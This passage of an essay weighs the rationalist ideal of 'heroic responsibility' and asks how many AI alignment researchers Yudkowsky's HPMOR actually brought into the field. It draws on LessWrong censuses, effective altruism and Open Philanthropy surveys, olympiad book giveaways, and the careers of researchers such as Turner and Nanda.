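Following up can also do damage, because she may distract an engineer at a bad moment or talk a tester out of a correct result. If she spoils more than about one in eighteen of the hand-offs that would have worked, the chain fails more often than it would without her. The table shows the chance that all four hand-offs work in organisations of different quality. Both checkers catch half the failures, but the clumsy one also spoils one good hand-off in ten.

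| Each hand-off works | Nobody checks | Careful checker | Clumsy checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 13% | 41% | 30% |
| 90% of the time | 66% | 81% | 55% |
| 99% of the time | 96% | 98% | 64% |

Checking other people's work becomes meddling when the checker does more damage than she repairs, and that depends on the organisation as much as on her. In a very bad organisation, even a clumsy checker more than doubles the chance of success. In a very good one, she ruins a third of the work, and even a careful checker can add almost nothing. Yudkowsky put Harry in a very bad organisation, and a newcomer who has just read the novel could easily assume that her employer is just as bad.

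Some defenders accept this implication. One wrote in the hospital discussion that if halting the human machine would do more harm than good, your heroic responsibility is to "shut up and watch others make horrible mistakes". That is sensible advice, but it is very different from the speech in LessWrong's entry, where Harry tells Hermione that "someone else being in charge isn't an excuse". The Berkeley commenter's version also works best when each problem has one known owner, because if ten people follow Harry's advice and follow up the same report, the engineer is interrupted ten times.

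Another person in the Berkeley commenter's discussion accepted the examples of the rain and the website but asked what it could mean to take responsibility for the whole world. This person wrote that even teaching something useful to most readers of online fan fiction would be practically a life's work for someone with above-average talent. The Berkeley commenter replied that the words mean the same thing at any scale, and mentioned MIRI as an organisation that had tried to take responsibility for the danger from AI. The meaning may well be the same, but someone who keeps the rain out of a building soon knows whether it worked, while someone trying to prevent human extinction may never learn which of her efforts did any good.

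Another participant explained how the distinction between causing a problem and taking responsibility for it can disappear. If you treat everything as something you might influence, then your failure to prevent a disaster becomes one of its causes. This participant still valued the habit because it makes people look for options they would otherwise dismiss as impossible. The distinction would probably be easier to maintain if people also limited how much they took on, but Harry's speech contains no such limit.

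### Starting without being asked

Ordinary responsibility comes with a role, so when no role covers a problem, everyone can do their duty while nobody works on it. Defenders of the ethos think AI alignment was in this position around 2000. The subject had no departments, no career path and very few donors, and someone who thought it mattered had nobody in charge to report it to. When told that saving the world is a team sport in which each person should contribute a part and trust others with the rest, one LessWrong commenter agreed that it takes a team. But the commenter called relying on unknown people to do the other parts "a very silly coordination strategy".

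In *On saving the world*, Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, describes his own experience of this attitude. He grew up Catholic, and at eight he asked his priest how to do something for the Lord. The adults made such a fuss that he realised most people don't act on what they believe. At fourteen he learned how the American government works and decided to save the world. He did not expect to succeed, but wrote that if one person's chance is one in a million, "there had better be a million people trying." He reasoned that if everyone gives up because the odds are hopeless, the rare person who could have succeeded will never try.

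If a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. But they have to try different things, or they will all succeed or fail together. The calculation also leaves out any harm the failed attempts do. A commenter under the essay remembered reading about communism as a child and thinking it ought to work, and suspected that a young adult who thought the same before the revolutions would have given it time and effort. The same commenter liked the line about a million people because being one of many made the task less frightening than it would be for a lone hero.

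Soares's story supports the defenders' view of motive better than it supports working alone. He spent about nine years trying to get better political systems adopted, much of that time with few people to discuss them with and no way to test his ideas. He would decide that a design was perfect, then months later find a fatal flaw he had been explaining away. The idea that human extinction might be a more urgent problem never occurred to him until he read Yudkowsky's Sequences. Knowing that this biased him towards Yudkowsky's view, he spent many months re-examining the question, and by July 2013 he agreed with MIRI. Finding people who had already got past the obstacles he was still facing was, he wrote, like "skipping ahead ten years". His determination had kept him working for most of a decade, but on what he later thought was the wrong problem.

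He doesn't mention HPMOR, and he traces his passion to childhood. Brodski writes in the HPMOR Podcast's notes on chapter 75 that his parents taught him this idea of responsibility, and that it was one reason he began to doubt their religion, since God plainly didn't live by it. Both men held the ethos before they could have read Harry's speech, which fits a selection effect. Defenders also can't credit the novel with supplying the field's founders, because Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI ten years before he published the first chapter, though it may have brought later recruits into the field.

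People who wait for a job won't enter a field that has none, but that doesn't mean only people willing to go without institutional backing would have started work on AI risk. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and studied the dangers of AI there, even though few academics took the subject seriously.

The argument is a much weaker reason to enter alignment today. AI companies employ alignment teams, universities teach the subject, and governments run institutes that test models. A graduate can apply for a post, and if she doesn't, somebody else will probably take it. Effective altruists often assume that the value of research grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of researchers. If so, the thousandth researcher adds about a hundredth of what the tenth did. The assumption is crude, but returns would have to diminish very slowly for "nobody else will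 do it" to be as good a reason now as in 2000. A larger field also contains more people who could take a harmful step alone, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

The argument still applies to gaps within the field. Large organisations have many problems that no team owns, such as a test result nobody follows up, a widely used tool nobody maintains, or a published finding nobody tries to repeat. The researcher who follows her report through four hand-offs is dealing with this kind of neglect. The work takes more patience than defiance, and she has to know her colleagues well enough to tell which row of the table they are in.

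## How many researchers the fiction brought in

Some people doubt that the stories had the large effect on alignment that critics and defenders of heroic responsibility both assume. They think HPMOR affected how its readers came to the field, but that most of them would have come anyway. Someone who finishes a very long novel about a child scientist probably already liked science and argument. Without the novel, she could still have found Yudkowsky's essays, which were free on LessWrong and covered much of the same ground. Whatever share of the field came through the book in 2012, companies, universities and effective altruism groups have since brought in many people who did not come through it.

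The doubters can point to Soares and Brodski, whose sense of duty predated the novel. They can also argue that people who say the novel brought them into the field may remember fairly well where they first met an idea, but can't know from memory what they would have done without the book. A survey can therefore count the people who credit HPMOR, but it gives only weak evidence of how many of them would have stayed away without it.

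### The LessWrong censuses

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's readers a dozen times since 2009, and they usually ask how people found the site. In 2013, 400 of 1,636 respondents (24.4%) said they had found it through HPMOR. Scott Alexander, who ran the survey in those years, reported almost the same share in *2014 Survey Results*: 385 of 1,503 people (25.6%). In that survey, 464 people had come through links from other sites, 199 through friends and 114 through search engines.

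All other fiction combined had brought in 17 people, or 1.1%. Rationalist fiction's influence on recruitment therefore came almost entirely from one book, HPMOR, which had two advantages over the other stories. It was enormously popular among readers of Harry Potter fan fiction, most of whom had never heard of Yudkowsky, and he published it under the pen name "Less Wrong", so anyone who searched for the author found the site.

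The table compares 2014 with two recent censuses. The percentages are shares of everyone who took part, including people who skipped the question.

| Census | Respondents | Came through HPMOR | Worked in or studied AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,503 | 385 (26%) | 42 (3%) |
| 2023 | 558 | 149 (27%) | 82 (15%) |
| 2024 | 279 | 57 (20%) | 41 (15%) |

HPMOR was still the most common answer in 2024, nearly ten years after the last chapter. Some of those answers came from new members. Of the 42 people who had joined within the past year, 8 had come through the novel, one fewer than had come through Alexander's blog. The sample is small, so the true share of newcomers could be anywhere from about 10% to 33%, but it is unlikely to be close to zero, which suggests the novel kept bringing people in after Yudkowsky finished it.

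The raw numbers are harder to interpret, because the number of respondents depends heavily on how well the organisers advertise. The people who answer also tend to be regulars. *2022 Survey Results* counted 186 responses, 172 of them from the first week. About half the respondents in 2014 had taken an earlier census, as had about half in 2024, so adding up the HPMOR column would count many people twice.

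The results of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) are overdue. The survey closed in early January 2026, and its organiser planned to write up the results later that month, but in June the list of results on LessWrong's *Surveys* page still ended with the 2024 census.

A bigger problem is that these surveys cover readers of a forum, few of whom work on alignment. In 2014 only 42 respondents gave AI as their field. If HPMOR had brought them to the forum at the same rate as everyone else, it would account for about 11 of them. The same calculation gives about 22 people for 2023 and 8 for 2024. Even these numbers are too high as counts of alignment researchers, since "AI" includes people who build advertising systems or study computer vision. The censuses show that the novel brought many people to a website where others discussed alignment, but not how many of those it brought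 went on to work on alignment themselves.

The 2014 census also asked whether people had read the novel, and the answers support the doubters. Of the 1,121 people who had read any of it, 897 had finished it and 224 had read part of it. At most 385 of them had found LessWrong through it, so at least 736, or about two in three, had arrived some other way. They may have read HPMOR because they were already on the site, or because they liked the kind of writing found in both. An alignment researcher's love of HPMOR is therefore poor evidence that the novel led her into the field.

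A further 210 people in 2014 had been around since the days of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences before LessWrong opened. They came before the novel existed, which proves that the essays could attract people without it. But they had found a blog that Yudkowsky shared with an economist, while many of HPMOR's readers had only been looking for more Harry Potter. Although the essays were available to those readers too, they might never have come across them, or might not have read a long essay on probability theory by a stranger if they had.

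### Effective altruism's surveys

Effective altruists have asked their own members the same question. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* reports that in an early survey, 257 respondents had heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than through any other source. The organisers had advertised the survey on LessWrong, though, so they were bound to reach many of its readers.

The organisation Rethink Priorities later took over the survey. In its *EA Survey 2020*, respondents chose from a fixed list of ways they might have first heard of effective altruism and could add details in their own words. Personal contact was the most common answer. HPMOR wasn't on the list, but some people who chose LessWrong mentioned it in their comments, so it accounted for part of LessWrong's share. That share has fallen since the early surveys, and the decline was still visible in the 2024 survey, which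 had about 40% fewer respondents than the 2022 survey.

The decline supports the doubters' point about numbers, but it doesn't show that the novel changed little. Suppose a book brings in 100 of a movement's 400 members, and 1,600 others then join for unrelated reasons. The book's share drops from 25% to 5%, but the same 100 people are still there and have had longer to become senior. The doubters need to show that most of the people the novel brought in would have joined anyway, and the number of later newcomers is not evidence of that.

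### Open Philanthropy's 217 people

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of the research on AI risk, ran the most useful survey between September and November 2020. It was open only to people the foundation had invited, and 217 responded. The foundation's staff or advisers expected most of them to do unusually valuable longtermist work, meaning work meant to benefit future generations, mainly by preventing catastrophes. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorts the respondents by the causes and types of job they were in or seemed likely to enter. Most people in the LessWrong censuses were not alignment researchers. This survey's respondents do include alignment researchers, but mixed with people who chose other problems or other kinds of work.

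Eli Rose, who ran the survey at the foundation, read each person's account of how they had come to such work and tagged where they first encountered what Open Philanthropy called "EA/EA-adjacent ideas". These included effective altruism itself, rationality, and the risk of human extinction as Bostrom had described it. HPMOR had its own tag, but the most common tag was personal contact, at about 26%. Open Philanthropy found that HPMOR and LessWrong had each introduced a somewhat larger share of these people than of those in the general survey of effective altruists. If the people most likely to do important work came through the novel more often than ordinary members did, the surveys of ordinary members may understate its contribution.

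The comparison is uncertain because the sample was so small. Rose tagged about 4% of the respondents as having first encountered the ideas in a class, compared with 2% in the general survey, but a commenter calculated that the true figure could be anywhere from 2.1% to 7.7%. A similar percentage for HPMOR would be just as uncertain.

The count also depends on whether a friend's recommendation is credited to the friend or to the book. If someone read all of HPMOR because a friend mentioned it in passing, and ended up spending their evenings on LessWrong, Rose credited HPMOR. He reasoned that anyone could have played the friend's part, "while HPMOR has to be HPMOR", but admitted that the distinction might be ill-advised. Another person had some part in 36% of the introductions, ten points more than the share he tagged as personal contact, so a different rule would have moved some credit from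 books and websites to friends. That rule would arguably have been just as fair, because a student whose friends recommend HPMOR probably has friends who would otherwise have recommended something similar.

The survey probably understates the novel's influence because it is likely to under-represent people who discovered HPMOR while Yudkowsky was still publishing chapters and advertising jobs in the notes. The foundation looked for people who had come to its advisers' notice since 2017, and Rose thought that most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018. The median respondent first encountered the ideas in 2015, the year HPMOR ended.

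#### What people said had helped them

The foundation also asked what had most increased the good that respondents expected to do, which comes closer to asking what had changed them. It measured this in four ways. Respondents listed the four most important factors in their lives, without prompting. Rose also counted everything else they mentioned while thinking of those factors. Respondents then rated 34 organisations, authors and meeting places on a scale from having hindered them a lot to having helped them a lot, and finally picked the three that had helped most. On the rating scale, a slight help scored 1 point, a help 3 and a large help 10, and hindrances received the matching negative scores.

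Yudkowsky's writing came near the top on most of these measures. Rose put it in the leading group, along with the writing of Bostrom and Peter Singer, 80,000 Hours (a careers advice organisation), the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute, and local and university groups. LessWrong and CFAR were in a second group, which did well on some measures and worse on others.

The doubters can't easily dismiss that finding, but it covers everything Yudkowsky wrote. The Sequences alone would probably have earned him a high place, and if they did, the result is consistent with the claim that readers didn't need the novel. No influence received more than 10% of the points, so the novel, which accounts for only part of Yudkowsky's share, must have received less.

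The unprompted lists are more direct evidence for the doubters' view. Respondents named 867 important factors, and only 45–50% of these had a clear connection with effective altruism or the ideas around it. The rest included a supportive family, an open-minded temperament and, in Rose's example, "my mom". If people who do this work think that about half of what led them to it had nothing to do with the movement or its reading list, they were probably different from their classmates to begin with.

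Some people had more than one route into this world, which bears on whether the readers would have come anyway. Thirteen of the 217 people (6%) said they had discovered two parts of it independently, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and only later realised that the two were connected. Rose guessed that the true figure was much higher, because nobody had asked them about it. Without LessWrong, such a person would still have had GiveWell, though it might have led her to global health instead of AI.

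All of these answers depend on people knowing what influenced them. Rose checked 50 respondents closely and found that about 20% had contradicted themselves. They had named an organisation, work or meeting place as one of the most important factors in their lives, but when they picked their top influences from the list, they left it out and chose something they hadn't named. He thought that some people, when asked whether an organisation had helped them, might be answering whether they liked it. The same confusion could easily inflate the reported influence of a much-loved novel.

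#### The people who left

Rose classed 10 of the 34 items on the list as rationalist. Respondents reported disliking these items, and being hindered by them, more often than the other 24. Some of the ten still did very well. The rationalist items seem to have helped many people a great deal while annoying a fair number of others.

Rose warned that the survey was "primarily data about success stories". It reached people whom the foundation already thought promising, so it missed anyone who had started towards this work and turned back. A student who opened HPMOR, found Harry insufferable, and decided that people who worry about AI must be like him would not appear in this survey or in a LessWrong census, though she might have made a good researcher. The higher rate of complaints among those who stayed gives reason to suspect that some such people exist, but doesn't show how many.

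### Books for olympiad winners

Some people were confident enough in the novel's power to recruit that they paid to give it away. In 2013, anonymous donors left paperbacks where gifted students might pick them up. In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of effective altruist donors, gave $28,000 to Mikhail Yagudin, who worked with effective altruists in Russia. The grant was to pay for copies for medallists at that year's European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad, which St Petersburg was due to host.

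The fund reasoned that many of the ablest people working on the long-term future had come to the field through HPMOR and said the book had shaped their approach. It also thought olympiad medallists were unusually likely to achieve a great deal in whatever they took up. The first reason has the same weakness as every recollection in this debate: it relies on people who read the book and joined the field, and leaves out those who read it and did something else. The second is sound, but it also supports the doubters, because teenagers who win medals for mathematics already get attention from universities, technology companies and one another, and so are more likely than most people to hear about AI risk without the book.

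Some effective altruists objected to the grant because the whole novel is free online, so the money would pay for paper and postage. They also wondered whether fan fiction was the best introduction to the subject, and how it would look for a charitable fund to give it to teenagers.

A grant-maker can answer the complaint about cost with arithmetic if she guesses what share of recipients the book will turn into alignment researchers. $28,000 buys 700 printed copies if each costs $40 to produce and deliver. If one recipient in 700 becomes an alignment researcher who otherwise wouldn't have, the fund has spent $28,000 per extra researcher, well under a year's salary in the field. If the share is one in 70,000, each extra researcher costs $2.8 million. Both guesses would have sounded reasonable in 2019, and they differ by a factor of a hundred. The critic who thought effective altruists fool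 themselves about long shots had this sort of calculation in mind.

The pandemic prevented the larger part of the plan. The 2020 olympiad took place in September, two months late, and contestants took the exams in their own countries, so there was no gathering in St Petersburg where books could be handed out.

Mikhail Samin, who had organised a crowdfunded Russian edition of HPMOR, later sent copies to about 1,500 winners of Russian olympiads. Unlike the surveys, his mailing has a known number of recipients. Survey respondents are already involved when they report what brought them in. A study of the mailing could in principle follow everyone who got a copy, including the majority who will presumably become engineers, bankers and mathematicians. The mailing also reached teenagers who never chose to read the novel, which removes part of the selection effect.

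To measure the book's effect, though, one also has to know what happens to olympiad winners who don't get a copy, which enthusiastic letters from recipients can't show. A better version of the project would choose half of 3,000 winners at random and send the novel only to them. Suppose that ten years later, 30 of the 1,500 winners who got the book work on alignment, compared with 15 of the 1,500 who didn't. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 13, so this result would be just large enough to suggest that the book had made a difference. If the numbers were 6 and 3, the book might still have doubled recruitment, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Detecting an effect that small would take nearly 6,000 winners in each group.

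### From credit to cause

More researchers may credit HPMOR with bringing them into alignment than would have stayed out of the field without it. In a hypothetical group of 100 alignment researchers, 20 say the book brought them in. If 15 of those 20 would have come anyway, through the Sequences, a friend or a university group, the book added 5 of the 100.

None of these figures is an estimate. The 20 is in the range of the LessWrong censuses, but those are mostly about people who don't work on alignment, and the 15 is a guess that no survey has tried to check. The result depends at least as much on the guess as on the count:

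| Researchers who credit the book | A quarter would have come anyway | Three-quarters would | Nineteen in twenty would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 in 100 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 25 in 100 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 1.25 |

People have put a lot of effort into finding out which row of the table is right and very little into finding out which column is. Moving from 20 to 25 in 100 hardly changes the result, but moving from the first column to the last turns the fiction from a major source of researchers into a trivial one. Anyone who quotes a census figure as the number of people the novel brought in is assuming that none of them would have come anyway, while those who dismiss the figure usually assume that nearly all of them would have.

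Even with the right column, the sum would leave out timing, since the 15 who would have come anyway might have come later. If the novel brought them in two years early on average, the field gained 30 years of work from them. If each of the other 5 stays for ten years, they contribute 50. The 15 would then account for more than a third of the novel's effect. Early years of work may also count for more than later ones, because the field was smaller.

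People who never credit the novel may also owe their careers to it. For example, a reader who joined in 2012 may have founded a student group, and a student who joined that group in 2019 would truthfully say that a friend introduced her. A reader who discovered MIRI through an author's note and donated every month might also have paid part of the salary of a researcher who had never opened the novel.

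Counting other omitted effects would lower the total. If HPMOR put off 3 people who would otherwise have joined, its net contribution falls from 5 to 2. If an organisation has money for ten researchers and hires a reader of HPMOR as one of them, it turns down whoever was eleventh on its list. The novel has then changed who does the work, which may still matter a great deal, without increasing the number of people doing it. This objection is more serious today, when many people apply for each post, than it was in 2013.

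Better data would narrow the range a lot, and some of it would be cheap to collect. Somebody could survey alignment researchers, drawn from a list of everyone employed in the field, and ask when they first read HPMOR, what they had already read by then, and who else in their lives was talking about AI. A researcher who had finished the Sequences before she started HPMOR belongs among those who would have come anyway. One who was studying law, had never heard of Yudkowsky and knew nobody interested in AI is a good candidate for the 5. The survey would also have to include people who left the field, and ideally some who considered joining it and decided not to.

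Translations offer another test, because volunteers finished them at different times in different languages. If the book recruits people who wouldn't otherwise have come, the number of newcomers from a country should rise in the years after its translation appears, compared with similar countries without one yet. Enthusiasts who read English would blur the comparison, since many of them wouldn't wait for a translation. LessWrong could also check its records for a rise in new accounts in the weeks around new chapters. A rise would show only that the novel sent people to the site. If those accounts were still active five years later, and their owners went to work in alignment more often than people who joined in quieter weeks, it would be much harder to argue that the book had no effect.

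## What the recruits went on to do

The best-known of the people who credit HPMOR most warmly worked on their own for a while but ended up on teams at Google DeepMind, rather than copying Harry by working alone on theory and taking little notice of their colleagues. They are Alex Turner and Neel Nanda, whom Max Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist, names in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction* (2025) among those HPMOR drew into the field. Both have also described this themselves.

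### Turner and Nanda

Turner makes the strongest claim for the novel. He read it in 2016, the year he graduated from Grinnell College in Iowa. He later gave a talk to computer science students there, published as *Transcript: "You Should Read HPMOR"*. He said that at college he had wanted a fancy car, though he didn't like driving, and had brought a Bible to his dormitory because it seemed wholesome. He had also thought of altruism as a set of duties, and stopped feeling guilty once he had donated and recycled, even though millions of people would still starve that year. HPMOR let him see the world through the eyes of someone trying to do as much good as possible. He compared reading it to the lab sessions of a programming course, where students learn through practice what a lecture on theory wouldn't teach them.

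Turner's account closely resembles Harry's speech in chapter 75, since he stopped believing that doing his part was enough. It is also the clearest first-hand report of a formation effect. He had taken psychology courses that should have taught him about his own biases, but says they never made him realise he ought to try to think better. Yet he also told the students that in 2016 he was already "willing to swim against social convention", so the contrarian streak that critics blame on the book may have been there before he read it.

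HPMOR didn't persuade Turner that AI was dangerous. In 2014 he had rolled his eyes at a news item in which Elon Musk worried about extinction, and reading the novel didn't immediately change his mind. *How to become an AI safety researcher* (2022), which traces the careers of eleven people, credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Turner read in 2017 while working on a doctorate in AI. In the talk, Turner says he looked for the best arguments on each side in 2018.

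Turner then taught himself a lot of mathematics from a research guide published by MIRI, which is the part of his story closest to the critics' picture. But he also made an effort to get to know safety researchers, and in 2018 he won an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. He then changed his doctoral subject and found a new supervisor to suit it. By the time of the talk he was publishing at leading AI conferences, where strangers review the work. By April 2024 he was a research scientist on Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team. He still liked the novel enough to have had a set of volumes printed for his younger brother, who was about to start college.

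Nanda gives the novel less credit. In the Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks*, he says he got into effective altruism through his university society and, when he was much younger, through LessWrong and HPMOR. He says the novel has "a very special place in my heart", but not which of the three mattered most. He had competed for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied pure mathematics at Cambridge, and planned to go into finance. Fairly late, he decided that the risk from AI was important enough to spend a year investigating, which he did through internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and CHAI. None of the projects quite suited him, but he came away sure that the problem mattered and that the people working on it hadn't solved it.

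He then joined the AI company Anthropic to work under Chris Olah on mechanistic interpretability, which means taking a trained neural network apart to find out what algorithms it has learned. After that he spent some time as an independent researcher living on grants. This part of his career most resembles lone heroics, but even then he supervised and collaborated with other people. Nanda was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in June 2026, according to his *About Me* page.

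Nanda doesn't have Harry's temperament either. He calls himself risk-averse and likes a stable, respected career. He deliberately spends time with friends who work on AI safety because their company reassures what he calls the "socially conformist part of me", but he admits that a false belief is hard to recognise when everyone around you holds it. He chose interpretability largely because he enjoyed it and was good at it. He was also glad that it didn't feel "guilt flavored", which is probably not how someone who had taken "it's always your fault" to heart would describe their choice.

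Nanda describes a way of working that is nearly the opposite of the one su3su2u1 objected to in HPMOR, where Harry thinks hard and then knows the answer. He says researchers can very easily fool themselves with an elegant theory of what a network is doing when the truth is boring. They may believe that a network is responding to special structure in its input, then try random input and get the same behaviour. Nanda likes the field because he can test an idea by writing some code and see the result almost at once. He has since told 80,000 Hours that he is a convert to probes, which are simple tools for reading information out of a model's internal state. He praised them as "really boring" and effective.

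### Other readers

Sonia Joseph first read HPMOR at 14 and read it four times in her teens, she told Bloomberg Businessweek for *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*. She felt out of place at her high school in suburban Massachusetts, and said the story "very much appeals to smart outsiders". She then looked for and found Yudkowsky's other writing. She later became an AI researcher, studying how vision models work internally. Her remark fits a selection effect, because she felt like an outsider before she read the book.

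A reader can take heroic responsibility very seriously and still work on something other than AI alignment, as the nurse who started LessWrong's argument about hospitals did.

Other rationalist fiction has also led readers to AI safety. A commenter on Harms's essay wrote that his *Crystal* trilogy, which begins with *Crystal Society*, was a major reason they became concerned about AI safety and led them directly to Bostrom's work. Turner had also gone from a novel to Bostrom. In both cases the fiction seems to have made the reader more receptive, while Bostrom's arguments supplied the reasons for worrying about AI in particular. If that is the usual pattern, the non-fiction a reader picks up next may affect her research more than the novel does.

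### Researchers who came another way

Harms loves fiction but doesn't credit it with bringing him to alignment. He grew up on the science-fiction novel *Dune*, and says it made him a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to take people beyond their present limits. But he found the field by stumbling on Yudkowsky's technical work, not by reading HPMOR. At MIRI he has developed a theory of corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. He was a rather solitary theorist when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025. Almost nobody had tested the theory in experiments, and Harms was appealing for collaborators.

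The eleven careers in *How to become an AI safety researcher* give the critics some support. Five of the researchers knew the rationalist community's ideas or writing before they worked on alignment, and all five turned to MIRI early. Justin Shovelain had read Yudkowsky on a mailing list around 2003, and broke off a doctorate to join MIRI's fellows programme. Ramana Kumar began reading LessWrong in 2008, read the Sequences, and later attended a MIRI workshop. William Saunders and John Wentworth took part in MIRI's summer fellowship, and Turner used its research guide. The other six accounts don't mention MIRI. Those people came to the field through psychology, a popular article about AI, moral philosophy or effective altruism, and most of them did their research in doctoral programmes.

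So an early interest in rationalist ideas went with an early interest in MIRI, where most of the work was theoretical. But only one of the five accounts, Turner's, lists HPMOR, and the others show that people could take the same route without it. Most of them later moved to other work. The table lists that work alongside that of three researchers who came by other routes.

| Researcher | Early influence | First alignment work | Later work |
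|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | HPMOR, then *Superintelligence* | Studied alone, then joined CHAI as an intern | Google DeepMind alignment team (2024) |
| Kumar | LessWrong and the Sequences | MIRI workshop, then joint research | DeepMind safety team (2022) |
| Saunders | Rationalist and effective altruist writing | MIRI fellowship | OpenAI alignment team (2022) |
| Shovelain | Yudkowsky's mailing-list posts | MIRI fellowship | Strategy at Convergence, which he co-founded (2022) |
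| Wentworth | His own interest in agency | MIRI fellowship | Independent theory (2022) |
| Nanda | HPMOR, LessWrong and a university group | Three internships | Leads an empirical team at Google DeepMind (2026) |
| Dan Hendrycks | Moral philosophy | Doctorate at Berkeley | Experiments on the reliability of deep learning (2022) |
| Ethan Perez | 80,000 Hours | Doctorate at New York University | Safety research on machine learning (2022) |

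Of the five who turned to MIRI early, only Wentworth was still an independent theorist in 2022. He had become fascinated by the nature of agency during five years as a data scientist, at first without thinking about AI. In 2018 he quit his job, and that same year MIRI researchers published essays on agency that resembled his private work. Shovelain, who had begun in technical research, was the one who went into strategy, the closest of these careers to policy work.

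A demanding morality can also lead to experimental work at a university, as it did for Hendrycks. In high school he read *The Limits of Morality* by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argues that morality may require much greater sacrifices than most people think. Hendrycks says the book motivated him to work exceptionally hard. In his first year at university an acquaintance suggested AI, and he chose it over a career in trading. Kagan's standard is at least as strict as Harry's, and Hendrycks also didn't follow most safety researchers of the time into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Perez came to safety more gradually. 80,000 Hours suggested that machine learning research could do a lot of good, he enjoyed his first project, and his interest in safety grew during his doctorate.

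Academic training doesn't neatly separate theorists from experimenters either. In response to the same article, a commenter counted how many research staff at several organisations had at least started a doctorate, and found 5 of 11 at MIRI and 1 of 8 at Redwood Research, a group known for its experiments. The numbers are tiny and come mostly from websites and LinkedIn pages, but they are no evidence that theorists avoided universities more than experimenters did.

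### Why a few careers can't give a rate

Nobody knows what share of the people HPMOR brought in became solitary theorists, and the known careers are too few to show it. A commenter on Harms's essay recalled that some people at CFAR's 2014 reunion looked for questions that would divide the participants in half, and that the first to do so was "Are you here because of HPMOR?" There were probably more HPMOR readers at that reunion than have ever published an account of their careers.

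Turner, Nanda and Joseph all worked in teams, but three careers would be too few to show how recruits generally worked, even if they had been chosen at random. If 63% of all the recruits worked alone, a random sample of three would still include only team members about 5% of the time (0.37^3 ≈ 0.05).

The known recruits aren't a random sample, either, because people hear about researchers who succeed. If 100 readers entered the field, half working alone and half in teams, and 2 of the loners and 10 of the team members became well known enough to be interviewed, 83% of the interviews would be with team members. Such a gap is plausible because companies publicise their staff, while a theorist who gives up after three years and returns to programming is unlikely to appear on a podcast. But loners often blog about themselves, while an engineer on a large team may never say in public what she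 read at 16. Another commenter on the essay suspected that people are embarrassed to admit that a story influenced them, because they want to seem serious. Like the MIT students who admit it only in private, they would be missing from any list of careers.

Even an accurate rate would need a comparison group. If nine in ten of HPMOR's recruits worked in teams, but so did nine in ten of everyone else, the book would have made no difference. A researcher could get much better evidence by tracing everyone who attended one of MIRI's summer programmes in a particular year, including those who later left, and finding out what had brought them there and what they were doing ten years later.

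### What researchers say about themselves

Surveys of the whole field aren't limited to famous people, though they contain little about fiction. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. The survey included a standard personality test.

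The researchers were more extraverted, conscientious, open to new ideas and prone to negative emotion than the general population. They scored slightly lower on agreeableness, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Fewer than 15% had a strong taste for risk. These results suggest that the typical alignment researcher isn't a reckless loner. AE Studio advertised its survey on LessWrong, so it should have reached a good many readers of HPMOR. But the company didn't report their results separately, so their scores could differ from everyone else's.

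Respondents' views of their work didn't match the critics' picture either. They were keenest on interpretability and on evaluations, which test what AI models can and will do, and much less enthusiastic about theory. More than 55% agreed that alignment should involve more disciplines. Both groups greatly overestimated how highly their own community valued intelligence, and underestimated how highly it valued hard work, collaboration and skill with people. The effective altruists' estimates were the furthest off. su3su2u1 complained that intelligence is the only trait that counts in HPMOR, and many people in these communities seem to suspect that their colleagues think the same way about real life. Judging by their answers, most of those colleagues don't, although respondents may have overstated how much they value teamwork.

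AE Studio found that researchers who preferred a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later were slightly more favourable to theoretical work. The correlation was 0.19, so this preference accounts for less than 4% of the variation in people's views of theory. AE Studio examined many relationships, and a few this strong would probably appear by chance.

One critic of the survey's sample had given up partway through because the survey was long and asked about things that didn't interest him. He guessed that busy people would do the same, leaving mostly junior researchers who weren't very involved. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about three-quarters had been doing it for more than a year. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an organisation. AE Studio also pointed out that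 $40 for a fifteen-minute survey comes to $160 an hour.

The reply is a good answer to the suspicion that these people weren't really alignment researchers, but a weaker one to the claim that they were junior, since most were under 30 and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. Sociable people may also be more willing to fill in surveys. And MIRI isn't among the employers respondents chose to name, so the survey may have missed the organisation where a critic would first look for solitary theorists.

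*Big Picture AI Safety* also includes no interviews with people at MIRI. The interviewer approached some, but none was available. He spoke to 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and one of his questions was what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Nine thought it had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments such as those in the Sequences and *Superintelligence*, eight called it too insular, and four saw too little independent thought. These are minimum numbers, since others may have agreed with a complaint without raising it.

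Turner, one of the interviewees, criticised long, abstract arguments that nobody had tried to test, and worried about "hero worship" of the community's leading thinkers. He tells students to read HPMOR, but he is also one of the sharper critics of how its author, Yudkowsky, argues. Reading the book doesn't seem to have made him defer to Yudkowsky, and he could reasonably say that he learned not to from Harry, its main character.

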